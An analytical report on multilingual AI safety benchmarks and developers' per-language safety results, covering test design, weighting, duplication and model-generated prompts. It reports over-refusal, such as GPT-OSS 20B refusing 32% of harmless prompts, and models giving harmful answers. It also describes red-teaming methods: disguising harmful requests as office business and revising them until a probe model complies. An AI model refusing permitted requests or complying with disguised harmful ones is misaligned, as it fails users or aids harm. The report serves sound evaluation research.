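| What it tests | Chatbots' answers | Guard models |

A news site might ask a chatbot for help publishing an AI-generated picture of a flood without the label that local rules require. This request doesn't clearly fit any category in AILuminate. The picture damages no living person's reputation and reveals no private information. The request would fall under non-violent crimes if it were part of a scam. Otherwise, a tester would probably have no prompt like it and no reason to mark a helpful answer as unacceptable.

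BabelSafe can directly cover requests to hide required AI disclosures, which Zhao and colleagues mention as an example of the conduct their prompts describe. One of its five Chinese sources is a set of measures on labelling AI-generated content, and its Italian categories include one for transparency and marking. For each rule, a model writes a prompt that breaks it and a similar one that follows it, such as a request for help applying the label correctly. Another version disguises the violation as routine office business. A good guard model flags the violations and allows the harmless request.

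For self-harm, AILuminate has better coverage than BabelSafe. AILuminate has 1,000 self-harm prompts in each of its two sets, but none of BabelSafe's seven Korean categories is specifically about self-harm or violence. BabelSafe's categories include transparency, conflicts of interest and confidentiality because those are typical subjects of AI legislation, and a list based on criminal law or medical practice would be different.

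BabelSafe's rules also depend on how much a government has written. The Chinese setting has 157 rules, while the Turkish one has ten, all from a single draft bill. The US rules come from a voluntary framework and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. GPT-5 turned the same law, the EU AI Act, into 41 rules in ten categories in Dutch, but 45 rules in 13 categories in Italian. Repeating the process within a language gave almost the same rules each time, so the differences between languages are probably not just random.

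Guard models did poorly when they were not given the rules. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of those written as office business. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with every prompt, caught 94% of the plain violations and 72% of the office ones. Supplying the rule is a sensible way to adapt a guard to local law, but it makes the comparison unequal. A guard that does not flag an unlabelled picture may be following its own policy correctly.

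The labels are also uncertain, even though Zhao and colleagues removed many disputed cases by keeping only items on which at least four of five language models agreed. People who saw the rules agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time on average, and 72.6% of the time for chatbot answers.

### Uneven counts and repeated prompts

The number of prompts for each risk type affects the score. The table uses the ChiSafe-PAS prompts that call for a refusal, but the harmful-response rates for the two models are invented.

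| Domain | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and illicit trade | 501 | 2% | 30% |
| Fraud | 303 | 5% | 5% |
| Self-harm and violence | 40 | 30% | 2% |
| Average over prompts | 844 | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Average over domains | | 12.3% | 12.3% |

Model A looks more than four times as safe as Model B because its serious weakness is in the domain with only 40 prompts. Giving each domain equal weight removes this effect, but it treats all three domains as equally common and serious.

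Yu and colleagues suggest weighting by how common each kind of request is in real chats:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model refused 84.8% of test prompts about sexual content, a topic that made up 5.93% of real queries. An estimated 0.90% of real queries are therefore about sexual content and not refused. The corresponding estimates are 0.15% for violence and extremism and about 0.001%, or one query in 90,000, for self-harm. Because of arithmetic errors, the paper's published table puts violence first, at 1.15%, and sexual content at 0.12%.

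The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. It also gives self-harm almost no weight in the total, even though one bad answer could contribute to a death. A measure of risk should therefore include severity as well as frequency. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Repeated prompts can distort an average in the same way. AdvBench, a 2023 set, contains 520 prompts generated by a language model, and many are near-copies, which reduces its effective sample size. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that answered only those 24 would have a harmful-response rate of 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for a model that failed only on a subject with a single prompt.

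*Intent Laundering* found that more than 11% of AdvBench's prompts are almost exact copies of another prompt in the dataset. HarmBench has less duplication, but 16% of its prompts have a close match at a looser similarity threshold, compared with 3.5% in a same-sized sample of mathematics problems.

Some newer work reports such repetition. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harm questions were redundant, all from one of its four sources. It counts the set as 162 questions, which widens the margin of error by about 11%.

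### Beyond the single harmful request

A dataset with equal numbers of distinct prompts in every category would still test only one kind of use, in which a user makes a single harmful request. AILuminate's hypothetical users are "malicious or vulnerable", but the vulnerable users appear only as people asking for something hazardous.

Many vulnerable people make innocent requests. Someone who has fallen for a lottery scam might ask how to transfer the "release fee" for the prize, and a helpful answer could cost them their savings. Under AILuminate's rules, an answer that explained the transfer and recommended consulting a professional might be acceptable as financial advice. The safe redirects in ChiSafe-PAS are more relevant to this problem, but only 31 of them are in the self-harm domain.

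Testers also can't tell whether a model refuses too much if they use only harmful requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) addresses this with three versions of each task: benign, dual-use (which could serve either purpose) and malicious. For example, an apprentice locksmith, a person who gives no reason and a burglar might all ask how to open the same lock. A list of harmful requests would include only the burglar's. With all three, a tester can see whether the model responds to the user's apparent intent or just to the subject. Four people checked the model-written prompts and nearly always agreed with the intended purpose, although they found about 7% of the prompts unnatural.

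Some failures appear only after several messages, such as the weakness in longer African-language conversations that Onuoha and colleagues discuss. Adding more single-message prompts, on any subject, would not have uncovered it.

AI agents can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. An agent can pay a fake invoice, for example, without writing a harmful sentence. Onuoha and colleagues left agents out of their audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data, but they discuss the Kiswahili part of the governments' agent test as a borderline case. They consider it well made, yet its tasks on fraud and data leaks match none of their six categories, which include self-harm, extremism and sexual content. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this test that "Kiswahili safety has been evaluated". A chatbot test on those six categories would likewise provide little evidence about whether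 an agent protects a user's bank details.

### The case for a short, fixed list

Designers have good reasons for keeping their lists of risk types short. If every developer chose its own, each could choose those its model handles well, and nobody could compare the results. A fixed list also lets developers track whether a new version is safer than the last. Short lists keep human labelling affordable.

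Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 in total to have five people label each of 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer. At that price, labelling 12,000 answers would cost roughly $22,000 for each model in each language, and labelling 300 would cost roughly $550.

*SoSBench* (2025) has 3,000 prompts about hazardous requests in six scientific domains. In those domains, a random selection of 300 prompts gives nearly the same comparison of models as the full set. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.997, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.990.

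The short version covers the same six domains, with 50 prompts from each, so the result doesn't support leaving out subjects. Neither version could show how the models would rank on family abuse or election rumours. Comparability is also a weaker requirement than safety, because a list can allow two models to be compared while missing the same serious failure in both.

The cost argument mostly supports using fewer prompts per subject, and the savings could pay for more subjects. Testers could compare models on a short common list of prompts and add a local list, scored separately, for each country or language. AILuminate's optional hazards already allow some variation between uses. At Souly and colleagues' price, labelling answers to 300 local prompts in each of ten languages would cost about $5,500 per model, a quarter of the cost of labelling 12,000 answers in one language. Writing the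 prompts would cost extra, and raters for some languages might cost more, but testers could reuse the prompts for many models.

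## Country-specific and template-based prompts drafted by language models

Writing local prompts by hand is slow and expensive, so two projects in 2026 had language models draft them. *XL-SafetyBench* uses models to search the web for harms that occur in a given country. In MSafeTemp, models translate English prompts and swap in local details.

### Fifty kinds of harm per country

XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries in one language each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (in Arabic). Most of its prompts are harmful requests in five categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict, and political misinformation. Each category has five subcategories shared by all ten countries, such as voice phishing, and five specific to each country.

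For each category, a model with web search proposed ten local subcategories, and a second model checked them until seven had passed. Two native speakers rated the seven, and the designers kept the best five. Models then wrote 16 requests for each subcategory and selected the best four, from which the native speakers picked three. Another model produced three disguised versions of each request. This gave 450 prompts per country (50 subcategories × 3 requests × 3 versions).

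One South Korean subcategory is *jeonse* fraud. Under a jeonse lease, the tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent, and gets it back when the lease ends. A landlord who hides the debts on a building can take a deposit that the tenant will never recover. A prompt about rental scams translated from English would probably concern a fake advert or a stolen month's rent instead. Other local subcategories include pilgrimage fraud in Indonesia and "bachelor bans" in Emirati housing. Some subcategories share a name across countries but cover different problems. Abuse of migrant workers appears on both the South Korean and Emirati lists, but the South Korean subcategory concerns farm and factory workers on employment permits, while the Emirati one mainly concerns domestic workers tied to a sponsor.

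The benchmark also has 100 harmless scenarios per country, five for each of 20 cultural sensitivities. In Türkiye, for example, people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In one scenario, a user might ask for a clean-up plan after a big dinner and mention, among many other details, that the leftover bread will go in the bin. The response should help with the plan but also take the sensitivity about bread into account. With 450 harmful prompts and 100 harmless scenarios for each of ten countries, the benchmark has 5,500 cases.

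The 20 native speakers all had a degree and had lived in their country for at least 15 years, but they could only reject and rank what the models wrote. They chose five subcategories out of seven and three requests out of four, which left most of the decisions to the models. The designers say that two native speakers reviewed every final item, but for harmful prompts, the last review stage they list covers the plain requests, before a model disguised them.

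The instructions to the models also shaped the lists. They required topics inherently associated with a country, which favours whatever the country is already known for. Japan's list includes glorifying *seppuku*, or ritual suicide, and the American list the Ku Klux Klan. For cultural sensitivities, the checking model had to reject anything shared by more than three countries. A taboo common to the whole Arab world could fail that check, even though a user in Dubai would mind a violation just as much.

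### Three measures

An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, sorted the answers to harmful requests into three groups. The harmful-response rate, or attack success rate, includes answers that give only partial or indirect guidance. The neutral-safe rate covers irrelevant or incoherent answers that don't engage with the request. The remaining answers are refusals in which the model recognised what the user wanted.

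The cultural sensitivity rate applies to the harmless scenarios:

cultural sensitivity = answers that point out the problem / answers that engage with the scenario

The two parts handle non-engagement differently. The cultural sensitivity rate excludes incoherent answers, but the harmful-response rate includes them in its denominator, which makes a model look safer.

### Results for ten international models

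The designers tested 37 models. Ten came from large international developers, and companies and institutes built the other 27 for one of the countries or its language. The table covers the ten international models, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Average harmful-response rate | Lowest country | Highest country | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | US and Indonesia, 0.4 | UAE, 9.1 | 68.2 |
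| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | India, 1.8 | UAE, 21.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1 | US, 7.1 | UAE, 40.4 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | US, 3.1 | Spain, 48.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | US, 30.4 | UAE, 78.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | Türkiye, 33.8 | UAE, 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | US, 29.1 | UAE, 80.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | US, 37.3 | UAE, 84.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | UAE, 68.7 | South Korea, 97.8 | 11.5 |
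| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | Indonesia, 96.7 | Japan, 100.0 | 13.8 |

Developers have since released newer models, so the table is less useful for judging which model is safest today than for showing how much each model's results varied between countries. GPT-5.4's rate was 30 percentage points higher in the UAE than in Türkiye, with the American rate (40.4%) between the two. Testing Grok only on the American prompts would have shown a rate of 3% and missed the 48% rate in Spain. Other Grok models had done worst in English on MultiJail, so even within one model family, the direction of the difference can change with the model or the prompts. Llama 4 did best in the UAE, where most of the other models did worst.

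Models that resisted harmful requests were not reliably good at noticing cultural problems. The correlation between the harmful-response rate and cultural sensitivity was −0.74 across all ten models, mostly due to three open-weight models. Among the other seven it was −0.27, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.85 to about +0.6. The designers recommend reporting the two scores separately, which is sensible whatever the true correlation, since Grok had a middling harmful-response rate but very low cultural sensitivity.

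Grok knew about most of the sensitivities. It recognised 84% of them when the designers asked about them in a short, direct question, almost exactly as many as GPT-5.4. In the longer scenarios, Grok recognised only 25% and GPT-5.4 64%. The scenarios differ from the direct questions in both length and framing, so the drop has more than one possible cause, but testing Grok only with direct questions about Turkish customs would clearly have overestimated its performance in the scenarios.

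### Non-engagement as false safety

Among the 27 national models, those with lower harmful-response rates tended to have higher non-engagement rates, with a correlation of −0.81. This is partly because the two rates are among three shares that must add up to 100%. If three such shares vary equally, any two of them will have a correlation of −0.5. The designers acknowledge this effect, and the individual models are better evidence than the correlation.

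Seven of the national models had harmful-response rates below 35%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and shows what share of the answers that engaged with the request were harmful.

| Model | Country | Harmful | Non-engagement | Refusal | Harmful share of engaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
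| Kumru 2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Param2 17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| SOLAR 100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 48% |
| Iberian 7B | Spain | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 45% |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

Param2 and Sarvam 105B answered the same Hindi prompts. A ministry that compared only their harmful-response rates would choose Param2, at 24% against 35%. But Param2's lower rate had little to do with refusing, since it refused just 3% of the requests, while Sarvam refused nearly two thirds. When Param2 gave a relevant answer, the answer was harmful about nine times in ten. That rate does not predict what Param2 would do if it engaged with every prompt, because the prompts it managed to answer may be unusual.

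Non-engagement has more than one cause. CroissantLLM, a very small model, scored 21.6% on a general-knowledge test in French, below the 25% expected from guessing, and engaged with only a quarter of the harmless scenarios. It could rarely give a useful answer to any prompt. Param2 engaged with 92% of the harmless scenarios, so its Hindi was usually good enough. The long disguised prompts may have confused it, or it may have hit its output limit, which was one of the shortest in the study. If the limit was the cause, raising it could turn many of Param2's harmless answers into harmful ones, with no change to the model itself.

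The international models had almost no non-engagement in these ten languages, all of which have plenty of digital text, so a low rate for these models mostly means refusal. The risk of mistaking non-engagement for safety is greatest for small models and for languages with less digital text, where testers also have the fewest other results for comparison. Once a judge has sorted the answers, publishing all three shares takes no extra work.

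Models built for a specific country also showed little sensitivity to that country's customs. The best of them, South Korea's EXAONE, had a cultural sensitivity rate of 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on the same Korean scenarios.

### Prompts selected for success

For each plain request, a model kept revising the disguised version until one of three "probe" models gave a harmful answer. Only successful versions entered the benchmark, so GPT-5.4's average of 47% does not mean that it gives harmful answers to half of the harmful requests it receives.

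Suppose a probe model gives harmful answers to 3% of 10,000 disguised requests, and the designers keep only those 300. The probe model's failure rate on the finished set is 100%. A second model that fails on half of the 300 would have a failure rate of 50%, even if its rate on the original 10,000 was also 3%.

The choice of probes can also favour some developers. Two of the three probes were OpenAI models and the third was a Google model, so the prompts target weaknesses that newer GPT and Gemini models may have inherited. This could explain some of the gap between them and the Claude models. It doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Llama and Mistral models did worst and were not probes. The designers accept that selection may have affected some models more than others.

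Comparisons between countries have a related problem, because the revisions stopped at the first success. If the probes were easy to mislead in Arabic, the Arabic prompts could stay fairly crude, while a language in which the probes were harder to mislead would end up with more effective prompts. This selection would hide some of the real differences between countries.

The average harmful-response rate was surprisingly similar on country-specific subcategories (45.3%) and shared ones (44.2%). The designers point out that the shared prompts also mention local banks, apps and laws. Selection may also explain the similarity, because both groups consist only of prompts that had already worked, and this would shrink any difference in how readily models refuse them. A fairer test of whether local harms pose a special problem would compare the plain requests, before anyone had selected them for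 success.

Each country is paired with a single language that no other country shares, so a high rate in the UAE could come from Arabic, from the subjects of the Emirati prompts, or from both. For the cultural scenarios, the designers partly separated the two by also asking about seven of the countries in English. The average barely changed, and no country's score moved by more than about six points, whereas scores in the main test differed by more than 30 points between countries. The designers report no such comparison for harmful requests. They plan to add countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. The prompts do not systematically cover dialects, and Hindi is the only language used for India.

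### From English seeds to two million prompts

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag released MSafeTemp in October (*How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026). It covers 60 languages, including Yoruba, Amharic, Zulu and Basque. None of its translations or variants were written by people.

The process starts with 2,700 English seed prompts: 2,500 from WildGuardMix, a collection for training guard models, and 200 from HarmBench. A model turns each seed into a template by replacing the phrases that make the prompt harmful with labelled gaps. One seed asks for reasons a fictional recruiter could give for rejecting women over 35, and its template has gaps for a protected group and a discriminatory trait. The model then translates the template, writes two paraphrases of it, and fills each of the three versions up to five times. A Swiss German version of the recruiter prompt is about older people in general.

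Two further branches use the same templates. One fills the gaps with harmless details, so that a tester can check whether a model refuses a harmless request worded almost like a harmful one. The other adds local details from a "cultural card", a list of groups, events, institutions and loaded terms that a model wrote for each language. In the Swiss German example, the recruiter now rejects asylum seekers because of "welfare tourism", a phrase from Swiss politics.

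LLM judges check the templates, translations and finished prompts. A Google model does the writing and an OpenAI model does most of the judging, to prevent a model from approving its own mistakes. WildGuardMix yields 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, mostly for training, and HarmBench yields 216,486 in 60 languages, for testing only.

### Results by language

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models. The table gives the harmful-response rates of three of them on the HarmBench prompts. The first row covers the unmodified English seed prompts, and translations with generic filler are below it.

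| Language | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English seeds | 0.0% | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| French | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Dutch | 6.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Japanese | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Greek | 24.4% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Basque | 18.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Amharic | 7.8% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Yoruba | 16.8% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Average of all generic variants | 13.7% | 5.3% | 4.2% |

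Olmo refused every English seed prompt but gave harmful answers to a quarter of the Greek and Bengali prompts. Llama gave harmful answers less often, on average, to the translated prompts than to the English seeds, but part of this drop came from the templates rather than the translation. Filling the English templates with new details had already lowered its rate from 13% to 8%. The amount of text available in a language was a poor predictor of how often a model gave harmful answers. Llama's rate was about as high in Japanese as in Bengali, and Olmo's was lower in Amharic than in Japanese. Qwen3.5 27B's rate was at most 1.2% in every language.

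Olmo's result in Amharic may be another case of false safety, since the HarmBench results don't separate refusals from incoherent answers. Refusal rates on the harmless counterparts can help identify such cases. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, refused 33% of the harmless prompts in English and none in Hausa. But it gave harmful answers to only 11% of the harmful prompts in Hausa. Unless it is much better at telling harmful from harmless in Hausa than in English, many of its other answers to the harmful prompts were probably too poor to do harm.

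The harmless counterparts also reveal models that achieve safety by refusing too much. GPT-OSS 20B had an average harmful-response rate of 0.4% but refused 32% of the harmless prompts. The second figure may somewhat overstate its excessive refusal. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them.

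### What the templates carry over

MSafeTemp has far more languages than any human-written set in this field, and its wording varies widely, but its subjects are limited to those of the 2,700 seeds. Of the 200 HarmBench seeds, one is mainly about religion, one is mainly about intellectual property, and none is mainly about personal data. The privacy and property category therefore consists of hundreds of versions of one English request in 60 languages. The WildGuardMix seeds are biased toward erotic content, which is their largest category at 22% of the prompts.

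The small number of seeds also limits precision. Neuwinger and colleagues account for this correctly by resampling seeds rather than single prompts when they calculate margins of error. Olmo's average is 13.7%, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval this wide, although Olmo answered more than 170,000. By the clustering formula in the first section, this implies a correlation of about 0.1 between versions of the same seed, and adding more paraphrases or languages would hardly narrow the interval.

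Local content makes up only about 5% of MSafeTemp, because just over a quarter of the templates had a gap that a local detail could fill. The cards for the WildGuardMix prompts are also short, with 19 to 68 entries and a median of 37. The Swahili card has 19, and five of them supply 77% of the local details in Swahili. Each language has one card, so Arabic has 33 entries for more than 20 countries. Most dialects have no card of their own, though Swiss German does.

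It is harder to say whether the local details matter. In a controlled comparison using the same wording, Olmo's harmful-response rate was 14.0% with generic details and 13.3% with local ones. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that localisation still finds new failures, because fewer than half of the requests that produced a failure with either kind of detail did so with both. However, results vary a lot between any two ways of filling the same template, and the study did not compare two batches of generic details to measure how much disagreement is normal. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of detail, about 45% occurred with local details, close to the 50% expected if local and generic details were interchangeable.

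One of their examples has a similar weakness. A smaller Olmo model refused five generic German prompts about harassment but answered the localised one. The generic prompt shown is about football fans harassing a referee. The localised one is about a real extremist movement harassing naturalised citizens, so it is more serious as well as more specific to Germany.

Very few people checked the prompts. Fifteen sets of ratings cover 11 languages, ten of them European and the other Chinese. Raters generally found the prompts natural, scoring them 4.4 out of 5 on average (3.4 in Greek). No one rated the Yoruba, Amharic, Hausa or Bengali prompts, so only models have judged the quality of MSafeTemp in the languages where it adds the most. Models also labelled the answers. When two judge models from another developer relabelled 5,000 of them, they agreed only moderately with the original judge on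 harmful answers (a kappa of 0.40 and 0.46), although the main differences between English and other languages mostly kept the same direction.

### Are generated prompts good enough?

Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading-comprehension tests that people had written. After they revised the instructions extensively, 73% of its questions for one test and 89% for the other followed the original rules. Researchers who compared edited passages generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones. But the generated material was easier for models and ranked them differently than the original tests did. Gill and colleagues conclude that validity alone does not show that a generated test can replace a human one.

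*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations* is more encouraging about rankings.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.743 between models' scores on generated questions and on human-written ones. When a weaker model wrote the questions, they were so easy that nearly every model got them right, and the correlation fell to 0.276. GPT-4.1, a stronger writer, produced clear and correct questions, but they resembled one another more than most other models' questions did.

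None of these tests concerned safety, and generated safety prompts aren't necessarily easy. XL-SafetyBench kept only successful prompts, which ensured that they were hard but made its rates weak evidence about ordinary use. MSafeTemp's HarmBench prompts also seem harder than the human-written Aya prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 15.9% of the HarmBench prompts and 0.8% of the Aya prompts, though a different judge labelled the Aya answers.

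The strongest case for generated prompts is that they help find failures. Olmo 3.1 32B refused all 200 HarmBench seeds, but it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the roughly 870 variants of each seed. Refusing the original wording is therefore weak evidence of safety, although this result does not measure how often the model fails. Generated prompts are also useful for training, which needs more examples than people can write. After training on MSafeTemp, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate on the HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data. However, Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0 to 68.5.

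Model-drafted prompts are weakest at covering harms that the models don't know about. A drafting model is unlikely to propose an insult that people use in one city and seldom write down, and a checking model that doesn't understand the insult may throw the prompt out. If the prompt is kept, the judge may still pass a hateful answer. Using models from different developers helps only if the models have different gaps, and they probably learned from much of the same web text. For this reason, ChiSafe-PAS got its Chinese underground slang from a native speaker. The results don't show which harms the models missed, so a larger generated set can look complete while missing the same harms as a smaller one.

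*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which uses models to rewrite test questions in more varied styles, warns that synthetic text simplifies how people communicate and recommends human-curated data where feasible. For safety prompts, the best use of people's time is probably writing seeds. If native speakers in each of ten countries contributed 200 local requests, a method like MSafeTemp's could start from 2,000 new seeds, ten times as many as MSafeTemp took from HarmBench, then vary their wording and produce harmless counterparts. Only some of these prompts would be worth translating, since a Swahili version of a Korean prompt about jeonse fraud would test very little.

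## What AI developers report about languages

Audits of open datasets don't cover the private prompts that companies use for their own tests. The main public record of those tests is what developers publish when they release a model, and in 2024 they published little.

In July 2024, Röttger and colleagues examined the safety results that developers reported for the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. The entries came from 29 separate releases. Developers reported safety figures for 16 of these releases and none for the other 13, including GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time. For 11 of the 16, developers used their own undisclosed data, and for three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) they used nothing else.

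Model releases used only 14 of the 144 open datasets in the review, and six of those were used just once. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, followed by BBQ, which tests for social bias. Among the top five, only Anthropic's collection of red-teaming conversations, used in three releases, consists of people's attempts to get harmful answers. Most MultiJail prompts come from this collection.

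### One test in seven languages

In its standard safety test, Anthropic sends its models single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It added Hindi in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with its models, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists the same seven languages. The company has since released an upgrade, Fable 5.2.

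The seven languages include some of the world's largest, but not Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian or Bengali. None originated in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. MultiJail's three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are not among the seven.

In February, Anthropic described its prompts as a "handwritten set of 6,000", but did not say with the results who wrote or translated them. The prompts in the seven languages are probably translations of one set, since Anthropic wrote that it now ran "all prompts" in Hindi. Its published overall rate is also the simple average of the seven language rates, as it would be if every language had the same number of prompts.

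Anthropic tests its models on the same 16 areas of its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow, in every language it covers. Its description of the test mentions no harms specific to a country. It also mentions no dialects, so "Arabic" may mean only the standard written language.

Local knowledge can matter even for a universal harm such as eating disorders. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the system prompt includes an instruction to refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. Anthropic's test measures whether an answer assists with harm, so an answer that sends a Korean speaker to an American helpline could still pass.

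### Results by language in February

The card for Opus 4.6 reports results separately for each language. Anthropic publishes the share of harmless answers, and the harmful-response rates in the table are calculated from those figures. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful | Sonnet 4.5, harmful | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5, over-refusal |
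|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 1.40% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.81% | 1.09% | 0.07% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 2.66% | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 1.54% | 0.54% | 0.09% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 2.91% | 0.82% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 1.96% | 0.35% | 0.06% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 2.08% | 1.06% | 0.13% |

Opus 4.6 had its highest harmful-response rate in English, nearly seven times its rate in Arabic. Sonnet 4.5, an older and smaller model from the same company, had its lowest rate in English and about twice that rate in Korean. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between models on MultiJail. Here it appears between two models from one developer, on that developer's own prompts.

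Opus 4.6 seems to have been more cautious in some languages rather than better at recognising harm. It refused harmless requests most often in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where its harmful-response rates were also among the lowest. Anthropic also suggests that the model's balance of caution differs between languages, but bases this only on the refusals of harmless requests and calls the harmful-response rates similar.

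Anthropic left out the margins of error for individual languages and did not say whether it used 6,000 prompts per language or in total, so it is hard to tell how much evidence supports the gap between English and Arabic. Assuming half the prompts are harmful, the English rate of 0.89% would mean about 27 failed prompts if each language has 6,000, or about four if 6,000 is the total for all seven languages.

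The grader's mistakes could also contribute to the gap, as the LLM judge's mistakes did in the governments' Japanese results. But they seem unlikely to explain all of it. If the true rates were equal and the grader caught every harmful answer in English, it would have to miss about 85% of those in Arabic to produce the whole gap.

Opus 4.6's low rate of unsafe responses to translated Arabic prompts did not carry over to local ones. Arabic was the safest of seven languages in Anthropic's test but by far the least safe of ten on XL-SafetyBench, which used Emirati prompts for Arabic. The rates from the two tests are not comparable, because XL-SafetyBench selected prompts that succeeded in eliciting unsafe responses. Still, the rankings differ so much that a developer can't use Anthropic's result to decide that Arabic needs no further work.

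### Pooled results since June

The safety sections of Anthropic's later cards combine the seven languages into one figure. The table shows the harmful-response rates from the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, June), Opus 5 (Anthropic, July) and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September). Other companies use the API to build the model into their own products, and Anthropic ran its API tests without a system prompt.

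| Model | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Anthropic changed the test after February, when Opus 4.6 scored 0.36% overall, so these higher rates don't show that newer models are less safe. Anthropic had described the February version as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models passed almost all of it.

A single model's score can change between reports. Anthropic reported a harmful-response rate of 1.49% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai in July and 0.46% in September. It attributed the differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". Fable 5's rate on the API was 3.06% both times, so the prompts probably stayed much the same, and the change may have come from the instructions on claude.ai. Fable 5 ranked behind Sonnet 5 on claude.ai in July but ranked first in September.

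The system prompt clearly has a large effect, since Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about eleven times as often on the API as on claude.ai. Because the results are pooled across languages, nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the instructions work as well in Hindi as in English. That matters to anyone who builds a local service on the API and must write their own safety instructions. Neither column includes the extra safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that Anthropic adds in production.

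### What a rate of 94.67% supports

Anthropic reports that 94.67% of Fable 5.1's answers on the API were harmless, with a margin of 0.73 points. This suggests that when someone sends the model a single harmful message like those in the test, in one of seven languages and without a system prompt, it avoids helping with the harm about 95% of the time. That rate is an average over the seven languages and 16 areas of harm.

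It does not give the rate for any individual language. If each language makes up a seventh of the test, as in February, the seven harmful-response rates must add up to 7 × 5.33 = 37.3 points. They could all be about 5%, or one could be 37% and the others zero. The second case is very unlikely, but only because of the February results, in which the largest gap between two languages for any model was about 1.5 points.

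The same calculation makes the claude.ai average more reassuring. The seven languages' rates add up to 7 × 0.47 = 3.3 points, so even the worst of them can't be much above 3% on these prompts. The average sets no such limit for Bengali or Swahili, which it doesn't include. It also gives Korean as much weight as English, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude's users in general get harmful answers.

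Averaging over 16 areas hides differences too. Fable 5.1's rate on the API was 1.67 points worse than Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs. If the areas have equal numbers of prompts and drugs caused more than half of the gap, Fable 5.1's rate on drugs was over 13 points worse (1.67 ÷ 2 × 16). Drugs were also the main weak area for Sonnet 5 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5.

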